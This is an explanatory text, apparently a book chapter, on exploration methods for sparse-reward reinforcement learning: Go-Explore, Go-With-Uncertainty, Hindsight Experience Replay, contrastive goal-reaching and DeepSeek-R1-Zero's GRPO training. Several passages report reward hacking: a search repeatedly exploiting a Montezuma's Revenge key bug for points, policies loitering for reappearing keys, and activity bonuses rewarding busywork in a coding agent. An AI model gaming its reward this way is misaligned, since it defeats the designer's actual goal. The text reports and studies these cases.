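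This is the best evidence for derailment, because the agent had found the grasp and had a reason to go back to it, but it does not fully isolate the cause. Go-Explore could restore a state in which the gripper already held the object, while the PPO agent had to pick it up again every time. Any difficulty in learning to grasp, whether or not random actions caused it, would have given Go-Explore a similar advantage. The designers had also chosen in advance to distinguish touching from grasping, which is a hint about progress even though it is not a reward.

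### The dispute over resets

The 2018 announcement claimed that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge. Readers objected within days because the search had run on a version of the game with no randomness, and the only randomness added for the trained networks was a random wait at the start. Random network distillation, by contrast, had trained with sticky actions throughout and could not restore saved positions.

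Lehman and colleagues tested their existing networks with sticky actions. The average score fell from 469,209 to 72,543 points for the version with game knowledge and from 35,410 to 19,540 for the version without it, but both still scored higher than earlier agents. When the researchers also added sticky actions to robustification, the averages rose to 281,264 and 33,836. These results addressed the complaint about testing but not the one about training.

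Lehman and colleagues replied that whether training can rely on a predictable simulator depends on what the game is supposed to represent. If the aim is a robot that works reliably in the real world, and a simulator is available, it should not matter that the simulator was predictable while the program searched for a solution. Most reinforcement learning already takes place in simulators because it needs so many attempts and can be dangerous. But some agents have to learn in the real world, where they face randomness from the start. The researchers proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases and conceded that random network distillation still held the record for the second.

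In a game without randomness, an agent can return to any cell by replaying the actions that led there, so it doesn't need to restore saved positions. However, Lehman and colleagues report that restoring positions directly solved the first level 45 times faster than replaying.

Removing randomness, or saving the results of lucky moments, can lead to solutions that do not work. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. If the highway has ten lanes and a random dash across each lane succeeds half the time, a search that saves after every lane gets across in about 20 tries. In fresh traffic, the same crossing succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. The archive would still keep this route instead of the overpass route because it is shorter, and robustification may never make it safe. Ecoffet and colleagues say that this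 was not a major obstacle in their experiments. They suggest running many searches to find out which routes are reliable, but had not tested this.

### Returning by policy

The version of Go-Explore that returns by policy does not use resets. It uses PPO to train a network that takes the current screen and a goal cell as input and learns to reach that cell. Distant goals were too difficult for the network, so the agent follows the best known route to the chosen cell one cell at a time. It receives a reward of 1 for each cell it reaches along the way and 3 for the last. Skipping ahead by up to nine cells on the route also counts.

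If the agent takes longer than expected to reach the next cell, its actions gradually become more random until it gets there. This deals with derailment without a reset, because the agent stays precise where it knows the route and experiments only where it is stuck. It also trains on saved successful routes, since the first success at a hard obstacle may be a rare accident.

Once it arrives, the agent either acts at random or uses the same network to aim for a neighbouring cell or another one in the archive. At first, the agent discovered new cells equally fast with either method. By the end, it had discovered about four times as many by aiming for cells as by acting at random, because an agent that has learned to climb a ladder or jump over a skull can do it again in a new room.

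This version used sticky actions throughout and averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion, with both scores still rising. The result settles one part of the dispute by showing that an agent that remembers cells and returns to them can beat earlier agents in a game that is random during training and can't be reset to a saved state.

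Ecoffet and colleagues tested policy-based Go-Explore only with cells based on game knowledge, so their results do not show that the method can work without resets and hand-written cells at the same time. The version with resets scored about 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge, which suggests that resets help a great deal. But the size of that gap is hard to interpret, because the two versions had different amounts of training and the policy-based agent's games ended at the first lost life, to avoid a bug in the emulator.

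### Go-With-Uncertainty

In 2026, Mhammedi and Cohan kept the resets but dropped both the cells and the archive. Their algorithm, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), runs many copies of a game at once and moves the failures to where the successes are. Each copy is called a *particle*. On Montezuma's Revenge there are 128, in four groups of 32, and each group repeats the following steps:

1. Every particle picks a random action and mostly sticks to it for 5 to 15 decisions. It stops early if it earns a reward or loses a life.
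2. The group's winner is the surviving particle with the highest score. If several are tied, the one with the most unfamiliar screen wins.
3. Every particle that lost a life becomes a clone of the winner. The other survivors carry on from where they are.
4. If no particle survives, all of them go back between one and three saves and try again. This is the *rollback*.
5. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's position.

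A group of particles whose best score is behind the overall leader's moves to the leader's position. The algorithm estimates how unfamiliar a screen is from the prediction error of random network distillation. It uses this error only to choose which particle to copy, so the search needs no policy, whereas in ordinary bonus methods the agent has to learn a new policy each time the bonus moves.

The cloning comes from a 1994 algorithm by David Aldous and Umesh Vazirani called Go-With-The-Winners. Mhammedi and Cohan show why it helps with a tree in which one long path leads to the goal. At every level, a particle on the right path has an even chance of turning off into a trap. In the traps, two thirds of all moves are fatal. If *x* is the fraction of particles on the right path, then after one step and the replacement of the dead it becomes

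$$x' = \frac{x/2}{x + (1-x)/3} = \frac{3x}{2(1+2x)}$$

The numerator is the half of the particles on the path that stay on it. The denominator is all the survivors, meaning every particle that started the step on the path plus a third of those in the traps. Starting from 1, the fraction falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and levels off at 1/4. With 128 particles, about 32 are on the right path at each depth after that, whereas a single random walker gets through 30 levels once in a billion attempts.

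The advantage exists only because the traps are deadly. If nothing died in them, the denominator would be 1 and the fraction would halve at every level, as it does for random walkers. This happens in the binary tree where a wrong turn looks exactly like a right one. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that every fixed search strategy takes exponential time on some trees.

Mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge quickly kill the player, but deaths alone were not enough to guide the search. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose winners at random from the survivors, the search did not complete the first level. A version without the step that moves the whole group to the winner's position did only slightly better.

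They ran the full search 100 times, with sticky actions. After 400 million frames, or about 11 hours, the best runs it had found averaged 98,249 points. They then trained policies on these runs with the backward algorithm:

| Game | Go-Explore, shrunken screens | GowU | Worst and best GowU training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 196,312 | 130,501 and 263,111 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 101,972 | 97,090 and 105,589 |
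| Venture | 2,281 | 6,436 | 4,743 and 9,357 |

Even GowU's worst run in each game scored far higher than Go-Explore did without game knowledge. On Pitfall, GowU came close to the 102,571 that Go-Explore reached with game knowledge. Training the policies took 15 to 20 billion frames, while the ten exploration searches that supplied each set of runs took 4 to 6 billion.

GowU can lose good positions that Go-Explore would usually keep. It deletes a saved position once no active particle descends from it, and it always favors a higher score over a more promising position with a lower score. Mhammedi and Cohan say the method is meant for tasks in which an agent that is not already doomed can still make progress. Montezuma's Revenge largely fits, because the first key reappears after a while, so an agent that has wasted it can get another. In a game where taking an early reward permanently rules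 out a later one, all 128 particles could end up unable to reach the later reward.

### What GowU received besides the score

Mhammedi and Cohan describe their Atari results as free of domain-specific knowledge, but their search used extra information about each game. It treated the loss of a single life as a failure, although the game continues, and in Pitfall it also treated any loss of points as a failure. That removes much of what makes Pitfall deceptive, because the search replaces a particle that hits a log with a clone of one that did not.

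Pitfall also has a 20-minute time limit. During exploration, Mhammedi and Cohan disabled it by writing to the emulator's memory at every step, so particles could keep looking for treasure indefinitely. They restored the limit for training and testing the policies. The final score of 101,972 was therefore reached within 20 minutes, but the exploration that made it possible was easier because it had no time limit.

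The search found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. If the explorer jumps from a rope onto a particular platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The first key then reappears, so a particle could repeat this forever without leaving the level, and a search that ranks particles by score would keep selecting it. The researchers wrote a detector that recognises the room and the jump from the screen and treats the particle as dead. This was reward hacking by a search that chose the highest score without a policy or a learned goal.

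The final scores still include a related trick, in which some of the best policies walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan consider this a feature of the game, and some levels do require the first room's key several times. But they discarded test games in which the agent collected 30 or more rewards of exactly 1,000 points in a row, to exclude a known way of staying in the treasure room forever.

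The robot tasks raise a similar question about what counts as sparse. Three of them use a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom, which has to open a door, hammer in a nail, or carry a ball to a target. A fourth has a four-legged robot walk through a large maze. GowU found solutions in all 100 searches for each task:

| Task | Average frames until the first solution | Success rate of trained policies |
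|---|---|---|
| Hammer a nail | 26,797 | 100.0% |
| Open a door | 272,688 | 98.1% |
| Move a ball | 275,372 | 95.2% |
| Walk through a maze | 10,161,272 | 96.1% |

The paper calls this a sparse-reward setting, and the policies trained only on the reward for completing the task. But during exploration, the hand also received a reward of 1 when it first touched the door handle, the hammer or the ball. If the hand then let go, the particle counted as dead. Both signals came from the simulator's internal data, which the final policies could not access.

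With these two rules, the algorithm first searches for contact with the object, then searches for a complete solution among states in which the hand is still touching it. This resembles the touching and grasping cells in the shelf task, except that here touching itself earns a reward. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that this goes beyond a purely sparse reward, but argue that it is much simpler than the dense rewards other methods need. They did not report how long the search takes without it. The maze is a cleaner test because its only extra rule is that a robot lying on its back has failed. It took at least 37 times as many frames as any of the hand tasks.

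GowU explored with sticky actions, which made its exploration harder than Go-Explore's in one respect. Its saved positions still preserved lucky outcomes, so the highway problem applies to GowU as well. The high scores after training suggest that most of its routes did not depend on luck.

### Learned and language-based choices

The hand-designed parts of Go-Explore are its cells and its rule for choosing among them. Cells made from shrunken screens suit games with a fixed camera and small moving figures, but in a three-dimensional game, turning the camera would change every block even if the player stayed still. Latent Go-Explore (2023) replaces the cells with features that a network learns during the search. The paper reports that this method explored Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall slightly better than the original. It adds that learning good features requires the varied experience the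 search is supposed to provide, and that nobody had tested whether Latent Go-Explore's runs could train a policy.

A language model can supply some of this judgement from what it already knows. In *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune had GPT-4 choose which saved state to return to, pick the actions to try there, and decide whether a new state was interesting enough to keep. A model trained on text about games can often distinguish a dead end from a room with a locked chest, which is impossible from visit counts alone. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the method reached a 100% success rate 70.8% faster than the best classic search algorithm they tested. It also succeeded in text-based games that required long exploration, where Reflexion failed completely.

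*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) applies a similar idea to text adventures in the Jericho collection. Its system, GLoW, keeps a set of the most valuable runs and has a language model analyse them to decide where to explore next. It then compares several attempts from the same point to identify which actions helped. GLoW scored about as well as the best reinforcement learning agents with 100 to 800 times fewer interactions with the games. Those agents started without any knowledge of language, so the difference reflects the language model's earlier training as well as GLoW's exploration method.

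## Hindsight Experience Replay: learning from failed robot attempts

Go-Explore saves the states it reaches and explores from them. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), an earlier method from OpenAI, treats the states it reaches as goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it shows how to hit that spot.

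### Relabelling a failed attempt

To learn from such examples, the agent needs a *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which takes both the state *s* and a goal *g* as input, like the network in policy-based Go-Explore. For a robot that pushes a box, the goal is a position on the table. The reward is 0 on each step when the box is at the goal and −1 on every other step.

HER repeats five steps:

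1. Choose a goal and run an episode in which the policy aims for it.
2. Store every step of the episode in memory, along with the goal and the reward.
3. Pick another goal that the agent did reach in that episode, such as the box's final position.
4. Store the same steps again with this new goal, and recalculate the rewards to match.
5. Train on random samples from the memory.

Steps 3 and 4 are called *goal relabelling*. The relabelled records are accurate because the robot's goal does not affect how the box responds to a push. But a robot aiming for the new goal might have acted differently, so HER needs an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

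### Flipping bits

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on strings of *n* bits. The agent gets a random starting string and a random target, and each action flips one bit. It has *n* actions to reach the target. Suppose the string has four bits, the target is 1110, and an untrained agent starts at 0000 and flips bits 4, 1, 2 and 1:

| Before | Action | After | Reward if the goal is 1110 | Reward if the goal is 0101 |
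|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | flip bit 4 | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
| 0001 | flip bit 1 | 1001 | −1 | −1 |
| 1001 | flip bit 2 | 1101 | −1 | −1 |
| 1101 | flip bit 1 | 0101 | −1 | 0 |

Every step has the same reward under the original target. Replacing that target with the final string gives the last step a different reward, so the agent can learn that flipping bit 1 turns 1101 into 0101. A neural network trained on many such episodes can learn the general rule of flipping a bit that differs from the goal. It can then reach targets that it never reached in training.

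DQN solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. Random play reaches a 13-bit target in at most about one episode in 630, and a 50-bit target in at most one in 22 trillion. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that an exploration bonus would not help, because the agent already sees many different strings and there are too many to visit them all.

This is consistent with the exponential bounds for the combination lock. In the bit-flipping task, the agent knows the target and only has to learn how its actions change the string. In the combination lock, the code is hidden, and learning how to reach a dead end does not help the agent open the lock.

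### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments tested a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper on three tasks. In *pushing*, the arm moves a box to a target on the table. In *sliding*, it hits a puck so that the puck stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. In *pick-and-place*, it lifts a box to a target in the air. The arm learned with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions such as arm movements.

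DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus based on visit counts produced some progress, but only on sliding. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly. An attempt counted as a success if the box ended within 7 cm of the target, or the puck within 20 cm.

For the pick-and-place task, half the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper, because the researchers could not train a policy otherwise. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

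The best rule for choosing substitute goals was to relabel each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode. Only this rule solved the sliding task almost perfectly. Positions drawn from the whole of training worked worst. HER also helped when every episode had the same goal, but the arm learned faster when the goals varied.

The researchers then ran the pick-and-place policy on a real robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained on exact box positions, but the real robot had to estimate them from camera images. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm, the policy succeeded in all five trials. Five trials is a small sample, since a policy with a true success rate of 55% would succeed in all five about one time in 20.

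### Why rewards for distance did worse

Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success-or-failure reward with several based on distance:

$$r = \lambda\, d^{\,p} - d'^{\,p}$$

Here *d* and *d′* are the object's distances from the target before and after the action, and *p* is 1 or 2. If $\lambda$ is 1, the arm gets a reward for progress, and if $\lambda$ is 0, it gets a penalty for the remaining distance. DDPG failed on all three tasks with each of these rewards, with or without HER.

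The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that a policy can score better on distance while succeeding less often. Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm from the target, while another puts it exactly on the target 80% of the time and leaves it 20 cm away otherwise. With a tolerance of 7 cm, the first policy never succeeds. But its average squared distance is 64 cm², compared with 80 cm² for the second, so a penalty on squared distance favours the first.

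The other reason is that distance rewards penalize clumsy attempts. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the target, and an untrained arm's push is equally likely to move it 10 cm closer or 10 cm further away. Leaving the box alone gives a squared distance of 400, while pushing it gives an average of 500. So the arm does better by not touching the box, and the researchers saw this behaviour in some experiments. With the success-or-failure reward, a bad push doesn't lower the reward, because the arm would have received −1 anyway.

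These were simple formulas, and the researchers note that successful robot projects without demonstrations had usually needed more complicated ones. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up from the same laboratory, found a smaller difference between sparse and dense rewards. It tested similar arm tasks and added a simulated hand that turns blocks, eggs and pens. HER did best with sparse rewards but could also learn from dense ones, while DDPG without HER usually learned more easily from dense rewards. The advantage of sparse rewards therefore depended on relabelling, which supplies the successes that sparse rewards otherwise lack.

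Plappert and colleagues think a network can predict success or failure more easily than a complicated function of distance and rotation. They add that a dense reward pushes the hand to turn an object straight towards the target, although getting a firm grip first might work better. These experiments measured how well agents learned, not how accurately each reward expresses what the designer wants.

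### Where relabelling fails

HER needs a rule for determining which goal a given state achieves, and a reward that it can recalculate for any goal. Goals defined by a box's position meet both conditions, but "finish the job as efficiently as possible" does not, because no state shows whether a more efficient way existed.

Relabelling can be applied to more kinds of tasks when goals are written in ordinary language. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to robot policies that follow written instructions. When the robot fails at a task, the method relabels the attempt with a task the robot did accomplish and trains on it, so that progress carries over to the original task. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs of language-model agents in a similar way. For example, an agent that was asked for a hotel under $100 but found one for $120 has completed a search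 for a hotel under $130. The method accepts a new goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two language models both report high confidence that the run achieved it. The quality of the training data therefore depends on how accurately those models assess the runs.

Relabelling can also mislead an agent when actions have random results. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) describes an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. With 100 states, this action reaches any chosen goal 1% of the time, but when relabelling makes the final state the goal, every use of the action looks like a success. HER also keeps the records with the original goals, but Blier and Ollivier prove that it still overestimates the action's value. In their experiment, the agent learned to choose this action every time.

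They also prove that HER has no such bias if actions always have the same result and the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. Many simulated robot tasks come close to meeting these conditions, and Plappert and colleagues had not noticed the problem in practice. *USHER* (2022) corrects the bias by reweighting relabelled steps, which raised success rates in a range of random environments.

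Distant goals are still difficult because HER can relabel an episode only with outcomes that occurred in it. An arm that never grasps an object produces no examples of putting one on a shelf. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, trained an arm with DDPG and HER to lift a box to various heights. When the required height was large enough, the arm could not learn the task in a reasonable time.

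Their solution is to have the agent aim for goals that it has already reached but only rarely, and explore from there, much as Go-Explore does. The agent switches to the real goals as they come within reach. It aims for a real goal with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\max(D - 3,\; 1)}$$

where *D* measures how poorly the goals reached so far cover the real ones. If some real goals lie entirely outside the explored region, *D* is infinite and $\alpha$ is 0. When *D* falls to 5, the agent aims for real goals half the time, and from 4 downwards it always does. On mazes and block stacking, the method needed less than a tenth of the experience that the best earlier method did.

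### Contrastive goal-reaching

HER still calculates a reward for each step. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can do without one. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains one network to turn a state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$ and another to turn a goal into a list $\psi(g)$. For each recorded step, the networks learn to pick out a state that came later in the same episode from a set of states that mostly came from other episodes. After training, up to a term that does not depend on the action,

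$$\phi(s,a) \cdot \psi(g) \approx \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The numerator is the probability of finding the agent at *g* some time after it takes action *a*, with later times weighted less. The denominator is how common *g* is overall. If an action makes *g* ten times as likely as usual, the score is about 2.3. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for its goal. Like HER, the method learns from whatever states the agent happened to reach.

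Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, made the problem harder by having the agent aim for the same distant goal in every episode, with no easier goals. The agent still trained its policy on other states from its own experience. The four tasks were a spiral maze and three in which a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or insert a peg in a hole. Random actions never solved any of the arm tasks in 75 million steps (600,000 episodes) per task.

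| Task | Average number of episodes before the first success |
|---|---|
| Lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Block into a bin | 9,329 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Peg in a hole | 15,895 |

The arm learned to move its gripper, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up, all before it had ever succeeded at the task. The method did better than one that practised on a range of goals designed by people. It also beat SAC, another algorithm for continuous actions, whether SAC used HER or a dense reward. Liu and colleagues had expected the method to explore badly, because its estimates for a goal it has never reached should be meaningless, and they could not explain why it worked.

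*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that the policy in effect maximises a hidden reward for reaching states that the networks represent with lists of numbers similar to the goal's. At first the networks barely distinguish one state from another, so every state resembles the goal. Training makes the states on failed paths less similar to it, and the agent moves on to states that still resemble the goal, much as it would with optimistic starting values. Once the agent reaches the goal, training makes the states on the successful path more similar to it, so the agent repeats the route.

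To test this, the researchers changed the numbers for one patch of a maze to match the goal's. The agent then detoured to that patch, even in episodes where it later reached the real goal. The method therefore does have a dense reward, which the agent learns rather than getting from a designer. Bastankhah and colleagues have not proved how many attempts the method needs, and in the worst case it might have to search every state.

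### Deeper networks and longer tasks

Reinforcement learning networks usually have two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used up to 1,024 layers for contrastive reinforcement learning. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved results two- to fivefold on robot-arm tasks and more than fiftyfold on some simulated humanoid tasks. The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal, so a fiftyfold gain means the agent with 4 layers spent at most 20 steps there.

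Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there. In a maze where a wall blocked the way, a 256-layer network learned to vault over it. Results in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, though the policy network had to stay at 512 because training became unstable above that.

Deeper networks did not help SAC or TD3, a similar algorithm, when they were combined with HER. They also did little for contrastive learning from a fixed set of recordings. Wang and colleagues also trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when a deep network had collected the experience, but both did badly when a shallow network had collected it. The gains from depth therefore came from both better exploration and a greater capacity to learn.

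Long tasks remained a weakness. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) replaced the contrastive method with one that maximises how long the agent stays at its goal. The new method did about as well on object-handling tasks and two to eight times better on long walking tasks.

*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) kept the contrastive method and added intermediate goals, or waypoints. Its system, C-Slerp, represents each state as a point on a many-dimensional sphere and places waypoints along an arc from the current state to the goal. In the simplest case, if the current state and goal are 90 degrees apart and the plan has two waypoints, they lie at 30 and 60 degrees. A learned rotation adjusts the arc, because getting from one state to another can be harder than getting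 back. The system estimates how many waypoints the task needs, aims for the furthest one that the policy seems able to reach, and replans as it goes.

C-Slerp learned to build towers of eight cubes when it could apply forces directly to the cubes, and towers of five with a gripper. It learned without rewards, demonstrations or a pretrained model. On the eight-cube tower, agents with exploration bonuses never succeeded in a billion steps, and versions of C-Slerp with a fixed number of waypoints made little progress. SAC with HER never built the five-cube tower with a gripper. Park and colleagues tested C-Slerp only in simulation, where the agent received exact positions instead of camera images, and they acknowledge that the amount of practice it needs would be costly on a real robot.

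## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a pretrained model as the source of first successes

Hindsight Experience Replay turns a failed attempt into a success by changing its goal. A language model often doesn't need this, because it has learned enough from text to solve some problems in its first few tries. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained such a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a reward for correct answers. The model became good at competition mathematics without first imitating worked solutions. The method requires the model to succeed occasionally from the start, and it has failed when the model had no such early successes.

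### Training on checked answers

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually train such a model on worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected it would limit exploration. They note that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them.

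Here the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and an episode is one complete answer of up to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 late in training. The reward comes only at the end. A program compared the final answer with the known one for mathematics problems and ran the model's code on a set of tests for programming problems. Answers that put the reasoning and the result between the right markers earned a second reward of equal weight. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had found such models prone to reward hacking.

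Training took 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of efforts to reproduce the result, lists 71.0% for single attempts, the figure in DeepSeek's first report.

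The answers also grew much longer. The model began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Nothing in the reward favoured length or checking. Presumably attempts in which the model caught its mistakes were correct more often, so training made them more common.

### What a group of attempts teaches

The learning algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), is a policy-gradient method that compares attempts at the same question. If the *G* attempts in a group receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt *i* is

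$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one attempt out of 16 is correct and all 16 get the same format reward. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives a single success almost four times the weight of each success in a group with eight.

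If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to it or skip the group to avoid dividing by zero. Either way, the reward contributes no gradient. The same happens when all 16 answers are correct, so the model also stops learning from questions it has mastered. The format reward can create differences within a group of wrong answers, but the model then learns only about formatting.

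GRPO gives the same credit to every token in an answer, including the useless ones, just as REINFORCE credits the coffee robot's pointless loop in the hall. PPO normally trains a second network to improve on this by predicting the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is very hard when the model may later retract what it has written. PPO also has a parameter, $\lambda$, that controls how quickly the direct influence of later rewards fades. At the usual setting of 0.95, that influence falls to $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, after 100 tokens, and PPO did considerably worse than GRPO in their comparison on a smaller model. PPO nearly caught up when $\lambda$ was set to 1, which stops the influence from fading.

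Whether a question teaches anything thus depends on the chance that its group contains a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that chance is $1-(1-p)^{16}$:

| Success rate of one attempt | Chance of any success in 16 | Questions with a success, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the rate of blind guessing on the AIME, about 60% of updates would contain no correct answer. At 10%, most questions in each update would have both correct and incorrect attempts to compare. R1-Zero's starting rate of 15.6% is an average over problems, some surely much harder for it than others. The easier ones were enough to begin with, and a habit learned on them, such as checking a calculation, can raise the success rate on the rest.

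### Why the search is not exponential in practice

As a search over tokens, writing a solution resembles a combination lock with thousands of steps and a vast number of possible actions at each. Most of those steps are trivial for a model that already writes correct sentences and algebra, so its success depends on how often it gets the difficult ones right. Suppose a solution involves 20 such decisions, each with ten options, and any wrong choice ruins it. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, while a model that gets each decision right 90% of the time succeeds in about 12% of attempts.

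With a pretrained model, the number of attempts needed for a success still grows exponentially with the number of decisions, but the base is much smaller. If the model gets each of 20 decisions right 70% of the time, its success rate is 0.08%, and at 50% it is about one in a million.

Guo and colleagues give much of the credit to pretraining. The web pages included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning had to pick out the good ones. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the first successes may owe something to other AI systems as well as to people. The Minecraft agent that learned from video similarly depended on pretraining, and failed to discover smelting until it had seen more footage of the early game.

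In early experiments with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters, the answers grew longer and more repetitive but not more accurate. Guo and colleagues concluded that the method needs a large model, but later results suggest that the content of pretraining matters at least as much. In their own experiment, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists 43.3% for a model trained from the next version of Qwen's mathematics model and 56.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, both with about 7 billion parameters.

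### Coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn this dependence on the base model into a theorem. They measure it with the *coverage coefficient*

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives response *y* to prompt *x*, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If the best policy always gives one particular answer and the base model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, the coefficient is 1,000. Roughly, it is the number of responses one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up.

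The best policy maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the penalty has strength $\beta$ and the maximum reward is $R_{\max}$, this policy can make a response at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the base model. With a maximum reward of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so an answer that the base model gives once in a billion attempts would still be rare. R1-Zero's penalty was a hundred times weaker, and its developers replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 updates, so this limit hardly applied.

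Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: how many responses the algorithm generates, and how many of them it sends to be checked. They prove that any algorithm in their framework that avoids checking a large share of all possible responses must, in the worst case, generate on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

responses. Their hard case has a single prompt with one hidden good response. The algorithm can either keep drawing from the base model until the response appears or try out different settings of the model's parameters. The second search takes exponentially many tries in the number of parameters, so it is no escape.

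Poor coverage need not increase the number of *checks* in the same way. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm generates many responses but has a pair checked only if the two differ in a way that earlier checks have not covered. It then uses the results to predict the rewards of other responses. Reducing the number of checks could help a lot when a human expert or a slow proof checker marks the responses, but it helps little when a program can compare two numbers, as in much of R1-Zero's training.

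These proofs cover simple models in which training adjusts the base model's probabilities through a weighted sum of fixed features, which is roughly like training only the last layer of a network. R1-Zero's training changed the whole network, which can also change the features, so the theorem can guide expectations about such systems but doesn't establish a limit on them.

### When the model almost never succeeds

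*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) details a failed attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software projects on GitHub. The model could run commands and edit files in a sealed copy of each project, and it received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. In almost every group of attempts, all the rewards were 0.

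The model got worse during the first run. Within 30 updates, its output had almost stopped varying and had shrunk to about four tokens. According to Verma, this happened because the few updates came from rare and noisy successes, and nothing in the training set-up kept the model's choices varied.

Over five more versions, Verma stabilized training and added small rewards for activity, such as running commands and changing files. Those rewards differed within groups, which produced a gradient, but it favoured activity whether or not it helped fix the bug. The last version ran for 146 steps without collapsing. Its average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

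Most tasks probably had a success rate far below the 5% average, because passing some tests is easier than passing them all and the best scores kept coming from the same tasks. If every task had a 5% chance of success, 56% of groups of 16 would contain at least one success. Verma blames the size of the model, the sparse reward and the small number of tasks, but the experiment cannot separate their effects. According to the book, other teams trained strong coding agents by using larger and more varied sets of tasks, denser rewards and models specialised in code.

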